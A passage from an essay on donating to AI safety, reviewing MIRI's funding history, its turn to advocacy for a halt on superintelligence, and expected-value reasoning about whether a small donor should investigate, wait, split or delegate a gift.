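The 2017 reviewer was impressed by "logical induction", a method for the problem of unproved statements. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it now had better grounds for thinking the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. This expected-value argument is more careful than "even a chance", because a qualified outsider had checked the work. The reasoning behind the later increases is harder to follow. Open Philanthropy cited its earlier reasoning in 2019, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) does the same for the largest grant. Together with money left from 2019, that grant covered roughly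 60 percent of MIRI's expected budget for two years, according to MIRI (2020). The four grants total about $14.6 million.

### From research to raising the alarm

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had run MIRI since the middle of the decade, lost faith in the research directions they had thought most promising and found no others that gave them much hope. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as a joke. Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, later told the US Senate that after more than a decade of research, humanity was nowhere near solving alignment. He thought it might take several generations.

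In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon wrote that because alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, MIRI would give priority to policy and communications, and would try to bring about an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One commenter expected the change to do net harm, because MIRI would probably fail to influence politics but succeed in discouraging people from technical research. The change did leave some researchers short of funding. According to a comment on a MIRI newsletter (2024), several former staff had applied for money to continue the work on agent foundations and had received relatively little.

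By 2025 MIRI was spending about $7.1 million a year, roughly 13 times the Institute's budget for 2009. Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's governance researchers drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes to stop dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe systems. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years had a target of $6 million and raised just over $1.8 million (MIRI 2025).

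In June 2026 MIRI launched a news channel, AI StopWatch. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) also reports that Soares took part in a television-style panel debate, which the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson closed by supporting a treaty to ban superintelligence. By the autumn, AI company heads and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown, and MIRI wrote that the global conversation about AI had begun.

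A campaign for a halt could itself do harm. If careful countries or companies stopped and reckless ones carried on, the reckless ones would be more likely to build superintelligence first. MIRI wants a worldwide agreement partly for this reason. If its fears are exaggerated, a successful halt would also delay cures and other benefits that advanced AI might bring.

### People, money and ideas

The best evidence that the Institute did good is its effect on other people. Tallinn said in 2011 that it had been the first group to alert him to the problem, and he considered this by far its most important contribution. He has since become one of the main funders of AI safety. Open Philanthropy wrote that its conversations with MIRI had helped lead it to investigate AI risk and eventually make it a focus area. Now called Coefficient Giving, it expects to give about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026.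 If MIRI deserves even 1 percent of the credit for that, its share is $10 million, more than it spent in 2025.

MIRI also supported two training organisations in their early days and inspired some researchers whose work Open Philanthropy thought useful. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for a smaller project to help programmers leave their jobs and retrain for AI safety. Even opponents acknowledge the influence. An essay reprinted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by writers whose critics say their work will destroy the world, calls Yudkowsky the AI safety community's central figure.

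But the same people could put others off. In its 2016 review, the foundation said that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers dismiss the alignment problem, or avoid working on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It thought MIRI could do more harm of this kind. Nobody has counted the researchers who stayed away. The field has grown enormously since then, so the harm can't have stopped it, but perhaps it would have grown sooner if its advocates had been more diplomatic.

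### The companies it may have helped to start

A more serious charge is that the Institute helped start the AI race it now wants to stop. The founders of DeepMind, later Google's main AI laboratory, met Peter Thiel through the Institute's 2010 conference, and he became one of their first investors. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led the first big funding round for Anthropic, whose co-founder Amodei had warned him ten years earlier about setting off the bomb.

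Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in February 2023. He wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate human-level AI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had drawn many people into the subject, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was there when OpenAI began, so he is a good witness to how that decision was made. But he was writing about a well-known critic of his company and may have exaggerated. Yudkowsky had written in 2021 that the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. If both men are right, the Institute did great harm by its co-founder's own standard.

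How much harm the Institute may have done depends on what would have happened without it. Deep learning came out of university research that owed little to the Institute, and after its success in image recognition in 2012, large technology companies had strong commercial reasons to pursue it. So the Institute may have brought powerful AI forward by a few years, a few months or hardly at all. Even a short acceleration could matter, because bringing the danger forward by a year removes the last year of preparation, when the safety field is largest and has the most advanced systems to study. An extra year of preparation would have added very little work in 2010, but at today's funding it would add about $1.85 billion worth.

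In the Institute's favour, founders who worry about AI may run safer companies than the people who would otherwise have led the field. Tallinn made a similar point in 2011, when he said the Institute's work would make it more likely that safety-aware developers built the first powerful systems. But each new company, however careful, also gives the others a reason to hurry. The evidence shows fairly clearly that the Institute had a large influence for its size. It doesn't show whether that influence raised or lowered the chance of catastrophe.

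### Judging a bet by how it turned out

Knowing the outcome can also mislead a donor about whether supporting the Institute was a good decision at the time. Suppose she thinks the research programme was equally likely to be a promising long shot, with a 1 in 5 chance of success, or a hopeless one, with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Success would have made her more than 99 percent sure that it was promising. Failure lowers her confidence only from 50 to about 44 percent, since most promising long shots fail too. She can learn more about whether the decision was good from the 2016 reviews, because they were written before anyone knew the outcome. The reviewers warned that the research wouldn't help much if deep learning succeeded quickly.

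The same caution applies to forecasts. Shariatmadari (2025) points out in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010 at the latest. This is a good reason to trust his dates less. But Shariatmadari adds that someone can be overconfident and inconsistent, and constantly predict doom, and still be right.

Amodei's remark about the bomb also looks more prophetic in hindsight than it was, because he named only a general possibility and didn't say which of the Institute's actions might set the bomb off. Karnofsky did name one, the design of a Friendly agent, but it came to nothing. If the Institute did harm, it was more likely by convincing ambitious people that powerful AI was possible. In 2011 most people would have considered raising awareness the safe part of the job. So a donor should take only a little comfort when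 a group says it has thought about how its work might backfire, because the group may have missed the way the harm would actually happen.

Survivorship also distorts the picture. People study the Institute's record because it lasted, and because it persuaded a rich programmer and a foundation with billions of dollars. Other small charities have warned about neglected dangers, influenced nobody and closed. A donor who wants to know what to expect from a new group would need to count those too. The available testimony is also selective. Tallinn and Altman can describe how the Institute changed their plans, but a student who read one of its essays in 2008, found it arrogant and went into another field has probably never written about it. The record also couldn't include an extinction caused by the Institute's work, because nobody would be left to assess it.

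An individual donor's share of these effects, good or bad, may be much smaller than an average would suggest. The Institute did much of its persuading on very little money, and an extra $1,000 in early 2011 would mostly have gone into a reserve, where it could not have affected the risk of a catastrophe. MIRI had a better use for new money in late 2025, when it told donors that funding would help determine whether it hired one or two more people for its communications team or many more. A gift for that purpose pays for more persuasion, the part of MIRI's work with the strongest record of changing what other people do, including in ways MIRI didn't intend.

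## Waiting, investigating or dividing the money

The donor's estimate puts AI safety slightly ahead of bednets, at about $3,300 per life compared with $4,000, but she has several reasons to distrust it. The AI safety charity may have no use for her $1,000, and its work may do harm. Besides giving today or refusing, she can pay to find out more, keep the money for later, split it, or let someone better informed decide.

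### Paying to find out

Suppose a safe charity would do 3 units of good with her whole budget. A doubtful one has a 2 percent chance of doing 100 units and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 0.02 × 100 = 2. If she had to choose now, she should pick the safe charity. But suppose she could learn the truth about the doubtful one by spending a tenth of her budget. She would then give the other nine-tenths to whichever charity was better:

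0.9 × (0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 3) ≈ 4.4.

This is better than giving to either charity immediately, even though there is a 98 percent chance that she will end up giving to the safe one, with less money left to give. Economists call the gain from deciding with better evidence the *value of information*. In this example, she should be willing to spend up to 39 percent of her budget to learn the truth.

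Real inquiries make mistakes. The table assumes that her inquiry still costs a tenth of the budget and is equally reliable whether the charity is good or useless.

| Chance that the inquiry is right | Chance that the charity is good, after a favourable report | Expected good |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.4 |
| 90% | 16% | 4.0 |
| 80% | 8% | 3.6 |
| 70% | 5% | 3.1 |
| 60% | 3% | 2.7 |

At 90 percent reliability, most of the favourable reports are wrong, because good charities are so rare. The inquiry is still worthwhile, since a 16 percent chance of 100 units is much better than a certain 3. At 60 percent, a favourable report raises the doubtful charity's expected value only to 2.97, still below the safe charity's 3. She would choose the safe charity whatever the report said, so the tenth she spent on the inquiry would be wasted. The inquiry breaks even at a reliability of about 67 percent.

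The possibility of harm makes investigating more valuable. If the doubtful charity has a 3 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 1 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value is still 2. But learning the truth now yields about 5.3, because the good outcome is more likely and she can avoid the harmful one.

A donor can learn whether a research group already has enough money for the year, or whether anyone plans to use its results, more easily than whether its work will help to prevent a catastrophe, which nobody can learn for $100. The answers can show that a charity is useless, but not that it is excellent. Suppose asking such questions would rule out half of the useless charities and none of the good ones. If asking costs a tenth of her budget, the expected good is 3.1, barely better than giving to the safe charity straight away. If an email is enough and asking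 costs only 1 percent of her budget, the expected good is 3.4. So she should start with the cheap questions, and stop when no likely answer would change her decision.

An inquiry costs about the same whether our donor has $1,000 to give or $100,000, which puts small donors at a disadvantage. The *Donation guide*, a June 2025 guide to AI safety giving, suggests that people giving up to $1,000 look for opportunities themselves only if they have at least an hour to spare. Others can use a fund or a donor lottery. In a lottery, 100 people might each put in $1,000, and the winner would decide where the $100,000 goes. Each person still directs $1,000 on average, but only the winner has to do the research. A $5,000 inquiry is five times our donor's budget but only 5 percent of the pot. However, she will probably lose, and she may not like what the winner chooses.

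### Keeping the money for a better group

In 2012, Karnofsky recommended putting money into a donor-advised fund instead of giving it to the Singularity Institute. He thought one person could set up the fund for several donors and include "existential risk" in its name. A new group would then know that money was available, and the Institute would know that it could lose its supporters to a better group. It had little reason to fear this while people supported it because nobody else was doing the work.

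Withholding money puts pressure on a weak organisation only if its staff know what would persuade the donor to give. Karnofsky, for example, said that clear public statements from Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil endorsing the Institute's arguments would have shifted his views somewhat. One person silently withholding $1,000 will probably have no effect, but 50 people who publish the same conditions might.

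Withholding money can also prevent a group from improving. Karnofsky didn't want to take the idea of withholding money to the extreme, and thought the case for giving the Institute some funding was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had. Muehlhauser said that most of the Institute's reforms had cost very little, which supports Karnofsky's view. A new group that can't yet pay its first employee is in a different position, because it can't get started if every donor waits for better groups to appear.

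A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* regrets having put a good part of his wealth into such a fund a year earlier, because he now thinks the best opportunities are not 501(c)(3) organisations, the American tax category for ordinary charities. He still sees a reason to wait, because he expects donors to be noticeably wiser in a year. A donor who kept her money in an ordinary savings account could act on what she learns, but she could also spend the money on herself.

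### How much delay costs

Waiting makes sense only if the money will still be useful later. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Michael Dickens (2026) considers how fast to spend the money in his donor-advised fund. He assumes that money stops mattering once the Singularity arrives. Because early gifts can have compounding effects and later ones benefit from better information, he would like to give the same amount every year until the Singularity.

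If the Singularity were five years away, he would give 20 percent of the fund a year, and if it were ten years away, 10 percent. If he thought the two dates equally likely, he would manage half the fund on each plan, giving 15 percent a year for five years and, if the Singularity hadn't come by then, 5 percent a year for another five. With a full range of possible dates and a median of seven years, the recommended schedule under the model is about 20 percent in the first year and less in each later year. He advises recalculating before each gift. A donor who expects the Singularity around 2050 could spread her money over much longer, while one who agrees with Christiano should give it away faster.

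Some people think large donors should hold back most of their money. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson argue that investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold if AI transforms the economy. Donors could then buy AI labour, so hiring would no longer limit how fast charities can grow. MacAskill worries that the plan could fail if learning to give well takes years of practice that AI labour can't shorten.

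*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that other donors' money is also invested in AI. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all funding. If she waits until her money has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will have grown to $1 trillion, and her share will be 1 percent. MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor give about 5 percent of their budget before the end of 2029, while the reply recommends 30 to 50 percent. The reply adds that early grants create new organisations and that donors can learn from the results.

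Our donor can make a similar calculation, assuming again that a dollar's effect is inversely proportional to the field's total spending so far. Suppose that total rises from $3 billion to $7 billion next year because the field receives a tenth of the annual wave Stan describes. Her $1,000 would have to grow to about $2,300 in that year to do as much good as it would now. A reader of Dickens's post thought AI-focused funds might return 50 to 100 percent a year, which wouldn't be enough. Dickens assumes 5 percent after inflation, and warned the reader that stocks that have done extremely well for three to five years tend to lag the market afterwards.

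Waiting could still be worthwhile if she learned enough. Go back to the two charities, and suppose that a year's delay would reveal the truth for free. The good that the doubtful charity might do falls from 100 units to 43 as the field grows, and there is a 10 percent chance that by then money can't help anyone. Waiting yields

0.9 × (0.02 × 43 + 0.98 × 3) ≈ 3.4,

which is slightly better than giving 3 units' worth now. But if the evidence that arrives is only 80 percent reliable, the result is 2.7 and she should give to the safe charity today. A year in which nothing dramatic happens would teach her much less than that about the danger, though it might show whether a young group can finish its first project.

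A more immediate reason not to wait is that other donors may soon have much more to give. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. A group that could use the money now may therefore get more out of $1,000 this winter than next autumn. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late, because organisations need years to earn the trust of officials and journalists.

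Charities have an interest in this argument. Gates (2026) writes in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that more funding for grassroots campaigns would be useful within weeks, not months. That may be true, but the groups wrote most of the post's descriptions themselves, and nobody had independently verified them. The donor can ask a group what it would do with her money in the next six weeks that it couldn't do six months from now.

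### Dividing it

A donor torn between bednets and AI safety may want to give $500 to each. Some very large funders do something similar. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes how the foundation divides its money among *worldviews*, or sets of debatable beliefs about what matters and how to achieve it. Their priorities are measurable help for poor people alive today, preventing global catastrophes, scientific progress and animal welfare.

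*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) gave the foundation's original reasons for dividing its money. Suppose a funder has ten worldviews to choose from, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Suppose also that giving ten times as much to any of them does only twice as much good, because the best projects get their money first. Spending everything on the best worldview then yields 10 units, and spreading it evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14. On these assumptions, the even split does more good unless the best worldview is at least nine times as good as each of the others. A funder who took Bostrom's 10^16 future lives at face value would consider the best worldview far more than nine times as good.

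This reasoning doesn't carry over to $1,000. A gift that small hardly changes how much good the next dollar can do, so if her first dollar does the most good in AI safety, the rest should go there too. On her estimates, $1,000 for AI safety saves 0.30 lives in expectation and an even split saves 0.28. Karnofsky and Coefficient Giving both accept that the comparison with investing doesn't justify splitting the money either. Investors diversify to avoid financial ruin, which a donor doesn't risk if a gift fails. Splitting the money to be surer of having done *some* good would mostly benefit her own peace of mind.

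This objection seems correct for someone who maximises expected value, but the loss from splitting is small here because her two estimates are close. If a $50 gift to the less promising group led her to read its reports and choose better next year, it could easily be worth the cost. The objection also assumes that one option is best. If the long-run effects of AI safety work are so unclear that she can only give a range from harm to benefit, she may not be able to rank the two charities by expected value.

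She may also be unsure about values. Perhaps she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that only people alive today should count, and a 30 percent chance that future people count equally. She could follow the view she finds more credible, which gives the other no influence. She could multiply each view's estimate by her credence in it, but then the 10^16 future lives would decide the result even if she gave the second view only 1 percent. Or she could divide the money in proportion to her credences, with $700 for the first view and $300 for the second. Coefficient Giving divides its funds roughly by how credible it finds each worldview, because it doubts that they can be compared on a common scale. It acknowledges that this position is controversial and that its giving will not do the most good by any single standard.

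Karnofsky also imagined people with different values making an agreement before any of them knew how rich they would be. They might agree that anyone who ended up vastly richer than the rest would put some of the money into the causes the others cared about. On Karnofsky's rough figures, whoever became rich would do only half as much good by their own standards, but the result would be far better by everyone else's. This is a fairly good argument for a billionaire to diversify, but it doesn't apply to a donor with $1,000. Coefficient Giving itself says that smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one area.

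### Letting someone else decide

Delegation suits a donor who trusts the cause but can't tell good groups from bad ones. She can give to a specialist fund or to a *regrantor*, an individual given a budget to grant at their own discretion. Either can spread the cost of research over much more money than she could give alone. In the two-charity example, a fund that is 90 percent reliable and takes 5 percent for its costs would yield 4.2 units, while doing her own research, with 80 percent reliability and a tenth of her budget spent on it, would yield 3.6.

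Specialists may also know things they can't publish, such as why a researcher left their last job. A regrantor who works in the field may hear about a project before it has a website. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) argues that rich donors, too, have reason to delegate. But a specialist's advantage depends on what the donor is unsure about. A fund manager with years in AI safety can probably judge an interpretability project better than the donor can, but is no better placed to say whether future people count. People who chose to work on the danger are also a poor source of advice on whether it is real.

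If many donors delegate to the same few people, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five funders has a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. If they judge independently, the chance that all five reject it is 0.3^5, or about 0.2 percent. If all five follow one adviser with the same error rate, the chance is 30 percent. Applicants may not realize that all five funders are relying on one opinion. Gates thinks grassroots advocacy is the most underfunded part of AI safety given its urgency. If that is right, funders who share an outlook may have overlooked it for the same reason, though they may also have considered it and judged it weak.

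Funders can also lose their money at the same time. Chen suspects that several of the largest have wealth that would fall together if AI companies crashed. Much of this giving comes from the effective altruism movement. Sam Bankman-Fried, once one of its main backers, went to prison for fraud, and an executive at an animal-welfare charity told Pollard that effective altruists had since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

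A small donor can reduce the problem a little by choosing a fund whose advisers are not the ones everybody else uses. Or she can give directly to a project she knows at first hand, perhaps because she has worked with the people running it. She then contributes an independent judgement as well as $1,000. If she would only copy the large funders' public grants, she may as well use a fund.

| Choice | The doubt it suits | When to avoid it |
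|---|---|---|
| Investigate | An affordable inquiry could answer the question | No likely answer would change her decision |
| Wait | No group is good enough yet, and better evidence or better groups should appear soon | The money is needed now, or she can't say what she is waiting for |
| Divide | She is torn between values that have no common scale, or has enough money to use up the best opportunities | One option is clearly best and her gift is small |
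| Delegate | She trusts the cause but can't judge the groups | Her doubt is about the danger itself, or the fund repeats everyone else's judgement |
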